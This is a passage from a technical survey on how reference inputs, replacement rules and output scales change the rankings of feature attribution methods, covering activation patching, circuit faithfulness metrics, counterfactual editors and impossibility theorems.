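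The corrected comprehensiveness scores are also less convincing than the sufficiency scores on IMDB. On SST-2 with Mistral, the random control beats every attribution method. With Llama, Grad-ELLM has the best average over five datasets, 0.919 against 0.887 for DeepLIFT, but this lead depends on its score of 2.398 on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no reading questions. A comprehensiveness score above 1 means zeroing some of the words moves the output further than zeroing all of them, which suggests the partly zeroed text is disrupting the model. Without BoolQ, Value Zeroing has the best average and Grad-ELLM comes fourth.

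Huang and Chan also ran a version that keeps the attention weights from the original text, so that the model cannot redirect its attention after the masking. Grad-ELLM's BoolQ score fell to 0.675. Its average rank on comprehensiveness fell from first to seventh of nine with Llama but stayed first with Mistral. Huang and Chan chose how many layers Grad-ELLM uses for each model and dataset using these same scores, which probably favours it over the other methods.

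### Counterfactuals from a second model

If unnatural inputs cause the problem, a language model can write natural ones. In *Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods*, Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh use one model, the editor, to change the words that an attribution picks out. To train the editor, they hide 5 to 50 percent of a text's tokens and have it restore them, given the text's label.

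The test hides the top 10 percent of tokens, and the editor fills the gaps to try to make the text fit the classifier's second choice of label. If the classifier's answer does not change, the test hides another 10 percent, up to a limit of 50 percent. The score is the average percentage hidden, and lower is better. The reasoning is that a faithful attribution finds the words the decision depends on, so the editor needs to change fewer words.

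They applied this to a version of Gemma-2b fine-tuned on each task and to the off-the-shelf instruction-tuned version. They counted a text as out of distribution if the classifier found it less likely than 99 percent of the original texts. These are the percentages for the instruction-tuned model on SST-2:

| Replacement | Words chosen by gradient norm | Words chosen by leave-one-out | Words chosen by KernelSHAP |
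|---|---|---|---|
| Editor: Pythia-1.4B | 1.4 | 1.6 | 1.7 |
| Editor: Pythia-2.8B | 2.6 | 1.3 | 2.3 |
| Editor: GPT-J-6B | 8.3 | 10.9 | 6.4 |
| Deletion | 19.9 | 32.8 | 81.4 |
| Mask token | 94.8 | 93.3 | 98.5 |
| Unknown-word token | 97.5 | 97.3 | 99.8 |
| No attention to the words | 80.9 | 62.6 | 74.1 |

The editors do produce much more natural inputs. The deletion row also shows a weakness in tests that use random controls. Deleting the words KernelSHAP selects produces out-of-distribution text four times as often as deleting the words gradient norm selects. Deleting the same number of random words controls for how many words a method removes, but not for how badly their removal breaks the sentence.

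For the fine-tuned model, no more than 3.4 percent of the SST-2 texts counted as out of distribution under any replacement rule, but this does not mean that the texts were natural. Masked texts exceeded the threshold less often (0.0 to 0.5 percent) than the original texts, about 1 percent of which exceed it by construction. Fine-tuning probably weakened the model's ability to tell normal text from broken text, as Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh also argue. Even so, the rankings of attribution methods for this model were similar under all seven rules. For the instruction-tuned model, only the rankings from the three editors agreed well with one another.

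Rankings can still depend on the choice of editor. Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh's averages cover six attribution methods on three datasets with two classifiers, which makes 90 comparisons between pairs of methods. In 16 of them, the order of the two methods changes with the editor, often with margins below one point. For the instruction-tuned model on SST-2, for example, leave-one-out is best with either Pythia editor, but gradient norm is best with GPT-J.

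This count leaves out GPT-J's averages for the instruction-tuned model on AG News because they conflict with the reported share of changed answers. The answer stayed the same for at least 78 percent of the texts, and each of these should count as 50 percent hidden. Every average should therefore be above 41 percent, but the reported averages range from 37.2 to 40.0 percent.

The editor's effect is clearest when the hidden words are random. On IMDB with the instruction-tuned model, rewriting random words with Pythia-1.4B changed the classifier's answer for 30.0 percent of texts, compared with 55.5 percent for GPT-J. On AG News, both Pythia editors changed more answers by rewriting random words than by rewriting the words chosen by any attribution method, so the test gives no reason to prefer any of those methods there.

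An editor also adds evidence, because its task is to make the text fit another label. Suppose a classifier labels "the film is dull" negative because of "dull", and a poor attribution ranks "is" first. The editor can write "the film isn't dull", and the label may change although "is" had little to do with the original one. Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh warn that an editor may also exploit shortcuts in the classifier. A faithful attribution should find a shortcut that is already in the text, but if the editor can insert one, such as "Rating: 9/10", at almost any position, even a poor attribution will score well.

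Generated text can also bring back the advantage a method gains when it shares settings with the test. *Double Trouble* (Pham, Bui and colleagues, 2021) examined Input Marginalization, which replaces each word with BERT's suggestions and measures the change in output. The evidence for this method came from a deletion test that also filled the gaps with BERT, and *Double Trouble* found that the test favoured the method. It also found that the method gives highly predictable words a score near zero even when the classifier relies on them, because BERT tends to put the same word back.

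## Scale and replacement in tests of a model's internal components

Attribution methods can also score the parts of a network instead of the words in a prompt. In a transformer, these parts are usually attention heads, which each compute their own attention weights, and MLPs, the small networks that process each token's vector between attention layers. To test a part, a researcher changes its activation, the vector it outputs, while the model runs. This doesn't require replacing any words in the prompt, but the researcher still has to choose a replacement activation and an output to measure.

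### Copying activations between runs

Activation patching takes the new activation from another run of the same model. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, illustrate it with a clean prompt, "The Eiffel Tower is in", and a corrupted prompt, "The Colosseum is in". The method has three steps:

1. Run the model on the clean prompt and store its activations.
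2. Run it on the corrupted prompt and record the output.
3. Run it on the corrupted prompt again, but overwrite one component's activation with the stored clean one.

If the output moves from "Rome" towards "Paris" in the third run, the component carries information that distinguishes the two prompts. The size of the effect depends on the metric:

effect in probability = p(Paris, patched) − p(Paris, corrupted)

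effect in logit difference = [ LD(patched) − LD(corrupted) ] / [ LD(clean) − LD(corrupted) ]

where LD is the logit of "Paris" minus the logit of "Rome". The corrupted prompt acts as the reference input, and the metric sets both the attributed quantity and its scale.

The corrupted prompt determines which components can show an effect. In *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024), replacing the Colosseum with the Louvre identifies components that process the landmark, while translating the prompt into Italian identifies components that track the language. Patching a component that has the same activation in both runs has no effect, just as a feature that equals its reference value scores zero.

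Researchers also patch in the opposite direction, copying corrupted activations into a clean run. Heimersheim and Nanda show that the two directions can disagree. If a later component needs both A and B, restoring A alone in a corrupted run doesn't recover the behaviour, but corrupting A alone in a clean run breaks it. If either A or B is enough, restoring A recovers the behaviour and corrupting A leaves it intact. In terms of coalition values, restoring a component measures what it adds to the empty coalition, and corrupting it gives its leave-one-out score.

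### Where GPT-2 XL recalls a fact

Zhang and Nanda tested an influential earlier claim that GPT-2 XL recalls facts mainly in its middle MLP layers, at the last token of the subject. They used 145 pairs of factual prompts and patched five neighbouring MLP layers at a time. They corrupted the subject either by replacing it with a similar one or by adding Gaussian noise to its embeddings. For each setting, they summed the patching effects over all layers at the last subject token and divided by the corresponding sum for the middle subject tokens:

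| Corruption | Ratio in probability | Ratio in logit difference |
|---|---|---|
| Token replacement | 4.33 | 1.22 |
| Gaussian noise | 1.74 | 0.77 |

The ratios compare positions in the prompt, not methods or models. With token replacement, the last subject token has 4.33 times the effect of the middle ones when measured in probability, but only 1.22 times when measured in logit difference. With Gaussian noise, the last token has a larger effect than the middle ones in probability but a smaller effect in logit difference.

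One likely reason is that probability exaggerates large effects when the corrupted probability is low. Suppose the corrupted probability is 0.02, and patching one position adds 1 to the log-odds while patching another adds 3. The first patch raises the probability by 0.033 and the second by 0.271, so the second effect is about 8 times as large as the first in probability, but only 3 times as large in log-odds.

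The corruption method also affects which layers stand out. At the last subject token, the highest effect in the middle layers was two to five times as large with Gaussian noise as with token replacement. But in some arithmetic tasks on another model, GPT-J, token replacement gave the sharper peak. These models are several years old and have at most 6 billion parameters, so the ratios are evidence that the settings can matter but don't estimate the size of the effect in current models.

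### Why probability can hide a component

Some components lower the output that researchers are trying to explain. One example comes from indirect object identification (IOI), a task in which a model completes "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to" with "Mary". GPT-2 Small has two attention heads, called negative name movers, that lower the model's score for the correct name.

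Zhang and Nanda counted a head as detected if its effect was at least two standard deviations from the average over all heads. When they corrupted the prompt by changing the second "John" to "Mary", the heads' effects on the answer's probability averaged 0.003, with a standard deviation of 0.015. A negative head therefore had to score below −0.027 to be detected. On the corrupted prompt, the model gave the original answer an average probability of only 0.03, and since a probability cannot fall below zero, no head could score below −0.03. One of the two negative heads scored −0.022 and went undetected, although it removed nearly three-quarters of the remaining probability. Using logit difference, which has no such floor, they detected both heads.

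With Gaussian noise, the correct name had an average probability of 0.13, and the probability metric also detected both heads. When Zhang and Nanda instead replaced all three names with unrelated ones, the probability fell to 0.0005 and the metric detected neither head. Whether a metric can reveal a negative component therefore depends partly on the reference.

Gaussian noise is also a problem because it creates out-of-distribution inputs. When Zhang and Nanda restored a group of heads that carry information about which name to avoid, the logit difference returned to 1.04 after token replacement but only to 0.49 after Gaussian noise. They recommend token replacement where a suitable substitute exists, and logit difference as the metric.

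Heimersheim and Nanda also trust logit difference most, partly because components' contributions add up in logits. A component that adds a fixed amount to a logit might raise the probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting probability. Like contrastive attribution, logit difference is also unaffected by components that favour all names equally.

But logit difference can improve even when a patch damages the model's computation. Suppose the clean model gives "Mary" a probability of 0.90 and "John" 0.05, and the corrupted model gives the reverse. If a patch disrupts the computation and leaves each name at 0.01, the logit difference rises from −2.89 to 0. This counts as recovering half of the clean performance, although the probability of "Mary" has fallen from 0.05 to 0.01. Heimersheim and Nanda therefore advise checking the individual answers and computing several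 metrics, since this takes little extra computation once the model has run.

The choice of metric doesn't always matter. *Weight Patching* (2026) compares two maps of the components in Llama-3.1-8B that are important for a task about capital cities. One is based on the change in the model's whole output distribution, and the other on similarity to an internal vector. The maps look nearly identical, but this is a visual comparison on one task.

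### Testing a whole circuit

Researchers often combine the important components into a circuit, a small part of the network that they propose as the mechanism for a task. A faithful circuit should behave like the full model. To test this, researchers keep the circuit's activations and ablate, or replace, the others. Zero ablation replaces them with zeros, mean ablation with their averages over other prompts, and resample ablation with the activations from one other prompt.

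Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, compared the procedures of seven earlier studies and found that no two were the same. They then varied the settings for the IOI circuit in GPT-2 Small, which had originally recovered 87 percent of the full model's logit difference. Resample ablation gave lower scores than mean ablation, but the difference was statistically significant only when they ablated whole components. Ablating individual connections instead gave much higher scores, with a median well over 100 percent when they followed the circuit's specified token positions. Ablating at every position lowered the scores.

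The order of averaging also mattered. The original study averaged the logit differences over all prompts and then computed a percentage. Computing a percentage for each prompt and then averaging the percentages gave substantially higher scores. Suppose the full model has logit differences of 4 and 0.1 on two prompts, and the circuit has 3 and 0.3. The circuit recovers 80 percent by the original calculation and 188 percent when the per-prompt percentages are averaged.

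Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, also compared two levels of detail, in circuits for a copying task. Keeping every outgoing connection from the circuit's components gave accuracies up to 85 percentage points higher than keeping only the connections the search had selected. Here the finer test gave the lower score, the opposite of what Miller and colleagues found for the IOI circuit.

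Miller and colleagues also show that the replacement rule can determine which circuit is correct. They studied a tiny transformer, built from a known program, that computes what share of the preceding characters are the letter x. One of its connections carries only information about token positions. Positions are the same in every prompt, so resample ablation leaves this information intact and the circuit needs the connection only under zero ablation, which destroys the information. Three search algorithms based on resample ablation had appeared to make mistakes when an earlier study compared their circuits with the zero-ablation answer, but all three matched the resample-ablation answer perfectly.

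### A benchmark with fixed settings

Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, fix both choices. Each example in the training, validation and test sets comes with set counterfactual inputs, which play the role of the corrupted prompt. The metric m is the difference between the logits of the original input's correct answer and the counterfactual input's correct answer. For a circuit C,

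f(C) = [ m(C) − m(empty circuit) ] / [ m(full model) − m(empty circuit) ]

The benchmark computes f for circuits containing from 0.1 to 100 percent of the model's connections and reports two areas:

CPR = ∫ f(C_k) dk

CMD = ∫ | 1 − f(C_k) | dk

where k is the share of connections kept. High CPR rewards circuits that perform the task well, while low CMD rewards circuits that match the full model, including components that hurt performance.

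Fixed settings make entries comparable but can still favour some of them. Edge attribution patching (EAP) uses gradients to estimate the effect of patching each connection. Mueller and colleagues ran it with counterfactual activations and with mean activations, then tested all circuits with counterfactual activations. The counterfactual version had the better CMD in all 11 combinations of task and model. They describe this as expected, partly because the search resembled the test. In a model trained to contain a known circuit, the mean version was slightly better at identifying the correct connections, scoring 0.78 against 0.73. This result comes from only one model, but it is a reason not to treat the 11 wins as proof that counterfactual activations identify circuits more accurately.

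A shared task later in 2025 kept the counterfactual inputs and the logit difference. The results from Arad, Belinkov and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*, show the two versions of EAP changing places between CMD and CPR in 2 of the 11 combinations:

| IOI model | CMD, mean (lower is better) | CMD, counterfactual | CPR, mean (higher is better) | CPR, counterfactual |
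|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5 | 0.18 | 0.15 | 0.71 | 0.26 |
| Llama-3.1 | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.98 | 0.85 |

The two scores cannot come from the same circuits. By definition, CMD is at least as large as the gap between CPR and 1, so a CPR of 0.26 requires a CMD of at least 0.74, but the reported CMD is 0.15. The connections were probably chosen separately for each score. One entry, *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task* (2025), describes doing this, keeping connections with consistently positive effects when the target is CPR. The choice of score can therefore change both the circuit a team submits and the team's rank.

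### Studies that varied the replacement

Other studies have since scored the same circuits under several replacement rules. Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, used mean ablation, resample ablation and "optimal" ablation, which learns constants that keep the output close to the full model's. The table shows f for four IOI circuits in GPT-2 Small, where 1 is ideal, and the share of the full model's wrong answers that each circuit reproduced under resample ablation:

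| Circuit | Size | f, mean | f, resample | f, optimal | Errors reproduced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manual | 26 heads | 0.956 | 0.644 | 0.906 | 40.6% |
| ACDC | 402 connections | 1.167 | 0.887 | 0.869 | 24.8% |
| EAP-IG | 6,498 connections | 0.987 | 0.905 | 0.985 | 51.4% |
| Edge Pruning | about 260 connections | 1.486 | 1.002 | 0.971 | 17.6% |

Of the four circuits, Edge Pruning's has the f furthest from 1 under mean ablation and closest to 1 under resample ablation. Four of the six pairs of circuits change order between those two rules. In a second task, completing Python documentation, three of the six pairs change order. The circuits differ greatly in size, so differences in their scores can't be attributed to the search methods alone. Zhang and colleagues also chose the EAP-IG and Edge Pruning circuits by their scores under resample ablation on validation data, which favours them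 under that rule. Edge Pruning's circuit has a nearly perfect f under resample ablation but reproduces the fewest of the model's errors, so a circuit can match the average logit difference and still miss most of the model's mistakes.

Changing the replacement rule during the search can change the circuit itself. On a task that involves choosing a later year, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, found a circuit of 28 connections in a small Llama model with mean activations and one of 16 with counterfactual activations. The overlap, which is the number of shared connections divided by the number that appear in at least one circuit, was 0.571, or 16/28, so the smaller circuit lies entirely inside the larger one. On subject-verb agreement, the two circuits had 24 and 25 connections and differed in only one. Similarly, *Induction Meets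 Biology* (2026) finds that different counterfactuals change the size of circuits in a protein model more than their shared core.

A badly matched reference can do more harm. *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026) describes a control that took replacement activations from the next prompt in the dataset. In one set of prompts, the next prompt had the same sentences with the labels swapped, so the control inserted evidence for the wrong answer. In another set, the next prompt followed the same rule with different symbols, so the control could only help. Correcting the reference reversed one result, lowering a circuit's score in a Qwen model from +0.49 to −0.28.

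### Matching the intervention to the attribution

Sparse autoencoders convert a model's activations into a long list of features, most of which are zero for any given input. These features are meant to be easier to interpret than the activations. In October 2026, Xie and Al-Moubayed tested whether SHAP identifies the features that affect GPT-2 Small's judgement of film reviews. They trained small classifiers, called probes, to predict sentiment from the features at the last token, and used SHAP to explain the probes' log-odds. To test the explanations, they changed features inside GPT-2 and measured the difference between its logits for "wonderful" and "awful".

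SHAP scores correlated more strongly with the sizes of the effects when the test added to a feature only at the last token, where the attributions had been computed, than when it added to the feature at every token. The last-token correlations were 0.256 for a linear probe and 0.279 for a small neural network. In the all-token test, the neural network's result was not statistically significant. SHAP's apparent failure was therefore partly due to the test intervening at more tokens than the attributions covered.

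Another mismatch affects the results on direction. For the linear probe, the SHAP score averaged over sentences is

weight × (average activation in the test sentences − average activation in the reference sentences)

Both sets of sentences are random samples from the same data, so the difference in brackets is mostly noise and its sign is close to arbitrary. The test instead adds to the feature, which shifts the probe's output in the direction of the weight's sign. SHAP's correlation with the direction of the effects was −0.054, compared with 0.410 for the probe weights alone. This is weak evidence against SHAP, because its averaged score measures something different from what the test measures.

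Xie and Al-Moubayed's test also used a different reference from SHAP. The test removed features by setting them to zero, whereas SHAP compares a feature with its average in the reference sentences. An inactive feature can therefore get a nonzero SHAP score even though setting it to zero changes nothing. For the neural network, scores computed separately for each sentence had a correlation of 0.345 with the sizes of the effects, compared with −0.223 for averaged scores. Among active features only, the averaged scores did better, with a correlation of 0.371 compared with 0.077. Setting each feature to its reference average instead of zero would remove this mismatch, but the SHAP scores would still explain the probe, while the test measured effects on GPT-2.

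## Whether a reversed ranking is an error or an answer to a different question

When two papers rank the same attribution methods in opposite orders, one of them may contain a mistake, or the two may have measured different things. The case for the second reading has four premises:

1. An attribution depends on its reference input and output scale.
2. A removal test has its own replacement rule and output scale.
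3. A method scores better when its settings match the test's.
4. No setting is correct for every purpose.

If all four hold, a ranking under one unreported setting does not show which method is more faithful in general, because it partly measures which method shares the test's settings.

### How far the premises hold

The first two premises have exceptions. Single-point gradients, some orderings of Shapley values, and tests on one input with a fixed number of removed words give the same ranking on every increasing output scale. So a reader can sometimes rule out the scale as the cause of a reversal without knowing which scale the test used.

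There is good evidence that methods do better in tests whose settings match their own. Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022), in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, trained models to predict life expectancy and loan repayment, then explained 100 test points with seven methods. Their tests either set the selected features to zero or added Gaussian noise to them, and measured the absolute change in the prediction. LIME, KernelSHAP, leave-one-out, Integrated Gradients and gradient × input did best with zeros, while the plain gradient and SmoothGrad did best with noise. This pattern held across datasets and models.

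The result with zeros is what one would expect from a linear model. With noise of the same size on each feature, the absolute change in a linear model's output depends only on the weights. In f = 3a + 2b, noise of size 1 changes the output by 3 for a and 2 for b, so a method that reports only the weights ranks the features correctly for that test.

*Path Choice Matters for Clear Attribution in Path Methods* (2024) explicitly describes the same advantage. Changing the reference hardly affected how its heat maps looked but significantly affected their deletion and insertion scores. The scores were best when the references matched those used in the *RISE* tests, which were black for deletion and a blurred picture for insertion.

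But a method does not always score best when it removes inputs the same way the test does. *The Solvability of Interpretability Evaluation Metrics* compared five methods on a sentiment classifier by deleting words. Leave-one-out also deletes words, yet it scored lower on comprehensiveness (0.509) than LIME (0.682) and Integrated Gradients (0.525), which used a reference of zeros. All five methods beat the random control on both comprehensiveness and sufficiency. In Delaunay's audit, too, every method beat the random control under each combination of removal rule and scale. The evidence that these methods carry some information about the model is therefore much more consistent than the evidence that one of them is best.

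The same paper points out that every method wins some test, because one can always score explanations by how close they are to that method's own output. One can also search for the explanation that wins a given test, and one such search reached a comprehensiveness of 0.740, higher than any of the five methods. The existence of a test that reverses a ranking therefore proves very little. A reversal matters if there is a good reason to use both tests, which depends on whether one setting can be more correct than another.

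### Faithfulness as an incomplete requirement

Shanklin and colleagues ask what could justify the choice of a test. They call two tests rank-non-equivalent if there is some model output for which one test strictly prefers explanation A to explanation B and the other strictly prefers B to A. Their proof that common tests disagree in this way uses the four-feature model described earlier, on which comprehensiveness and sufficiency prefer different attributions. Switching off one feature at a time lowers the output by 12, 3, 2 and 1. Three attributions then get these scores:

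| Attribution | Infidelity (lower is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (12, 3, 2, 1) | **0** | 19 | 14 |
| (2, 4, 3, 1) | 25.5 | **13** | 15 |
| (2, 1, 4, 3) | 28 | 14 | **19** |

Each attribution ranks first on one test. The attribution in the top row predicts every single-feature drop exactly but ranks last on the other two tests, which remove or keep two features at once. All the calculations are exact, so sampling noise cannot explain the disagreement.

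Shanklin and colleagues describe a faithfulness test by three parts:

- the comparisons, which are the altered inputs that the test sets against the original
- the assessment, which determines what response from the model counts in the explanation's favour
- the aggregation, which combines the assessments into one number

The comprehensiveness test uses the text without the highlighted words for comparison, and counts a fall in the output in the explanation's favour. The insertion test uses partly restored pictures, counts a high output in the explanation's favour, and averages over the steps. Eight existing tests have been rebuilt in this form, and each rebuilt version has been proved to rank explanations exactly as the original does.

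The replacement rule is part of the comparisons. The framework has no separate component for the output scale, because it takes the model's score as given. The assessment could include a change from probabilities to log-odds, since the difference in log-odds can be computed from two probabilities, but not a change to raw logits, which probabilities don't determine.

Their definition of disagreement also applies to one output at a time, so it doesn't cover reversals that appear only in averages over a dataset. For example, when the number of removed words is fixed, average comprehensiveness can rank two methods one way in probability and the other way in log-odds.

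Shanklin and colleagues consider three reasons why tests might disagree: researchers may hold rival ideas of faithfulness, they may complete a shared but incomplete requirement in different ways, or they may measure the same thing with different errors. They argue that the second reason best explains the differences among the eight tests. Faithfulness requires an explanation's claim about the model to be accurate, but a list of highlighted words can be read as more than one claim. It could mean that the prediction depends on those words, which comprehensiveness checks, or that those words are enough to support the prediction, which sufficiency checks, and either claim can be true without the other.

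Part of this argument follows from how Shanklin and colleagues set up their framework. It includes only tests that judge an explanation by the model's outputs on altered inputs, so they necessarily share that standard. Someone who thinks a faithful explanation must match the model's internal computation has a rival idea of faithfulness, and the eight tests cannot show that few people hold it. Shanklin and colleagues limit their conclusion to the kind of test they study. They also leave open whether the choice of reference is part of defining what a test measures or a source of measurement error, and say this can depend on the setting and the method.

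### What a credit denial settles

Some settings can be better than others for a stated use. Shanklin and colleagues use the procedure from Wells Fargo to examine the notices that US lenders must send to rejected applicants. The procedure groups related features into factors, compares the applicant with an approved reference profile, and computes each factor's Shapley value in log-odds. The notice names the factors with the largest values.

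They argue that the reference should be close to the line between approval and refusal. A notice explains why the lender refused the application instead of approving it, and Congress intended it partly to help applicants see where they fell short. An example in official guidance also compares the applicant with people at or slightly above the passing score. The Wells Fargo procedure allows such a reference, but its published illustration uses a favourable profile, at the 75th percentile of each feature.

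These reasons narrow the choice of reference but don't settle it. The same guidance also accepts the average of all applicants as a comparison, so the case for a reference near the line rests mainly on the purpose of the notice. Many profiles also lie on the line. Suppose a lender refuses anyone for whom 3a + 2b exceeds 15, and an applicant with a = 4 and b = 5 scores 22. The profiles (3, 3) and (2, 4.5) both score exactly 15. With (3, 3) as the reference, a contributes 3 and b contributes 4. With (2, 4.5), a contributes 6 and b contributes 1. A notice that gives only one reason would therefore name b with the first reference and a with the second.

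The setting gives less guidance on features that interact. In an example from Shanklin and colleagues, a short credit history and high use of available credit together add 4 to the log-odds of default, but neither adds anything alone. Late payments add 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. The Shapley value assigns 2 to each of the interacting factors, so a notice that lists the two largest contributions names late payments and inquiries. Yet correcting either interacting factor would lower the log-odds by 4, more than correcting either factor in the notice. If the lender had the wrong figure for credit use, the notice would give the applicant no reason to check it.

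Ranking factors by the effect of correcting each one alone fails in a different case, when a penalty applies if either of two factors is bad and both are. Correcting one then changes nothing, so neither gets any credit. Shanklin and colleagues conclude that the purpose of the notice is a reason against the Shapley ranking here but does not determine which ranking should replace it. They adopt log-odds from the Wells Fargo procedure without arguing for that scale, so the case study does not settle which output scale to use either.

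The claim that no setting is correct for every purpose therefore still holds, but some settings are better than others for a given purpose. If a lender needs to explain why an applicant missed the cut-off, using a ranking based on the 75th percentile in the notice would be a mistake, because that ranking answers a different question.

### When the test itself is at fault

A different objection is that some removal tests answer no useful question, because they measure how a model responds to inputs it would never otherwise receive. Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2023) show in *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* how badly this can distort a score. To an existing classifier they added a detector trained to distinguish ordinary film reviews, highlighted words alone, and reviews with those words removed. The combined system sent ordinary reviews to the original classifier, but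 gave the original label a probability of 1 for the highlighted words alone and 0 for reviews without them.

Accuracy on ordinary reviews did not change, and the explanations of those reviews stayed the same. Comprehensiveness changed as follows:

| Source of the highlights | Original classifier | With the detector |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | 0.18 | 0.89 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.26 | 0.83 |
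| LIME | 0.38 | 0.82 |
| Random control | 0.01 | 0.65 |

With the detector, even random highlights score higher than LIME does on the original classifier. The ranking of the three attribution methods also reverses. Hsia and colleagues trained a separate detector for each method, so the new order probably reflects how easily each detector recognized the cut-up reviews.

This reversal is an error if the explanation is supposed to cover only how the classifier treats real reviews, which is what most users of a film-review classifier care about. Nothing relevant to them has changed, so the new scores are misleading. But if the explanation should cover the whole function, including its behaviour on fragments, the detector is a real change that a test should reflect. However, Hsia and colleagues built the detector to exploit the test, and their result does not show that ordinary training produces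 anything as extreme.

Strange inputs cannot explain every reversal. Even for a linear model, which responds to a change in a feature in the same way everywhere, the best method depends on the replacement rule, as *Back to the Baseline* argues. A 74-year-old man can be compared with other older men or with the general population, and both of the resulting rankings are legitimate. *ICE*'s reversal between deletion and infill on e-SNLI is harder to interpret because both rules leave broken text, so neither result clearly shows how the model treats normal sentences.

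Hsia and colleagues discuss a proposal from *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* to make altered inputs familiar to the model by adding randomly masked copies of the texts to its training data. This suits a model that is not yet trained. Retraining an existing model produces a different model, and an explanation of the new model may not apply to the old one. Familiar inputs also don't guarantee a sound test. A second benchmark, EVAL-X, scores highlighted words with an evaluator trained on randomly masked texts, and Hsia and colleagues obtained the best possible scores on it with highlights that merely encoded the label.

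### Two theorems and their limits

Two mathematical results can seem to prove that no ranking of attribution methods means anything. Neither goes that far.

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, study methods whose scores sum to the difference between the model's output at the input and at the reference, and which, in a model without interactions, score each feature as if it were alone. SHAP and Integrated Gradients are two such methods. Even with only one feature, these methods can give the same score to models that respond in opposite directions to a small change. Let the input be x = 1 and the reference 0. The models f = x and f = 3x − 2x² both rise from 0 to 1, so x scores 1 in each. But a small increase in x from 1 raises the output of the first model and lowers the output of the second.

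The theorem generalizes this example. In a sufficiently flexible class of models, such as neural networks of reasonable size, any score for a feature is compatible with any behaviour near the input. Someone who sees only the score cannot be sure of predicting better than chance whether raising the feature would raise the output, or whether small changes in the feature affect the output at all.

This is a worst-case result, so Bilodeau and colleagues also ran experiments on eight datasets, with ten trained networks for each. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing on both questions in almost every experiment. The plain gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME did much better on some tabular datasets, but on images every method was close to random guessing.

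SHAP satisfies both requirements in the theorem, although Sarpong and Commey describe the theorem as proof that no attribution method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements at once. The theorem limits what a user can conclude from the scores about nearby inputs. In the one-feature example, a score of 1 is still the correct measure of how much the output differs from its value at the reference. The theorem also assumes that some reference values lie outside the range the user is asking about, so it does not cover a user who asks about the range from 0 to 1 and takes 0 as the reference.

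Some methods can still be better than others under the theorem. For small enough changes, the gradient reliably shows whether the model responds to a feature, while SHAP and Integrated Gradients may not. For larger changes, running the model many times works. Bilodeau and colleagues calculate that, for ten features and a model whose output cannot change faster than its input, about 20,000 runs would detect a response more than 90 percent of the time, with no false detections. Once the task is clearly defined, it has a right answer, and researchers can rank methods against it without choosing a replacement rule.

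Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) later extended the negative result to a wider range of explanations in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*. They call an explanation informative if it narrows the functions that the model could be to a less complex set. By this measure, SHAP is uninformative about decision trees in general but informative about shallow ones. Gradients are informative if the model is known to have small gradients and little curvature. So a user needs to know something about the model as well as the attribution's settings.

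Han and colleagues show that eight common methods each fit a simple model to the complex one over some neighbourhood of altered inputs. The methods differ in the neighbourhood and in how they measure the error. LIME and KernelSHAP switch features on and off, SmoothGrad adds noise, and Integrated Gradients scales the whole input. Let d be the smallest worst-case error that any model of the simple kind can achieve over all inputs. Han and colleagues prove a "no free lunch" theorem, which states that however well an explanation fits one neighbourhood, its largest error on some other neighbourhood is at least d.

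This result rules out a simple explanation that is accurate everywhere for a complex model. The proof finds an input where the explanation fails and builds a neighbourhood around it, but that input may not matter in practice. One method could therefore still beat another on every neighbourhood of practical interest, or be better on average.

The theorem implies nothing when the model is itself of the simple kind, because d is then zero. Rankings can still reverse, as they do for f = 3a + 2b. These reversals come from comparing the input with different references, not from a failure to approximate the model, so they are the clearest examples of different answers to different questions.

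### Choosing settings in order to win

If several settings are defensible, a researcher can pick the one that favours a chosen method. Wickstrøm and colleagues treat this as an attack on the evaluation. They considered 18 combinations of settings common in the literature: three patch sizes, three replacement rules (uniform noise, normal noise and blurring), and attributions with or without normalization. For each of three methods on each of four image datasets, they looked for a combination that improved that method's score relative to the other two.

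These are the deletion scores for 500 small chest X-rays, where lower is better and the best score in each row is in bold:

| Settings chosen to favour | LRP | Saliency | KernelSHAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| No method (starting settings) | **21.31** | 23.28 | 22.06 |
| LRP | **43.53** | 47.42 | 45.30 |
| Saliency | 25.86 | **19.61** | 19.99 |
| KernelSHAP | 26.42 | 19.95 | **19.55** |

LRP falls from first place to a clear last. Saliency and KernelSHAP differ by only about 2 percent in the last two rows, so another sample of X-rays might reverse their order. Scores from different rows are not comparable, because the areas appear to be sums over removal steps, and smaller patches require more steps. The same problem affects a second experiment, which searched for each method's best score separately. LRP's score on handwritten digits fell from 25.20 to 7.86, but some of that drop probably came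 from using larger patches.

Across the four datasets, there were eight attempts to favour a method that did not already lead under the starting settings. Three put that method first, two of them on the X-rays. The other five failed, including both attempts on ImageNet, where saliency kept its lead.

Those failures do not prove that the order could not change. The search favored settings where a method scored well relative to the sum of the other scores, and the method need not rank first in those settings. Wickstrøm and colleagues report each method's average rank over the settings, on a scale where 0 is best. Saliency has the worst average on ImageNet, at 0.41, compared with 0.26 for LRP. If those ranks compare average scores over the images, saliency must have ranked below another method under some settings that the search did not select.

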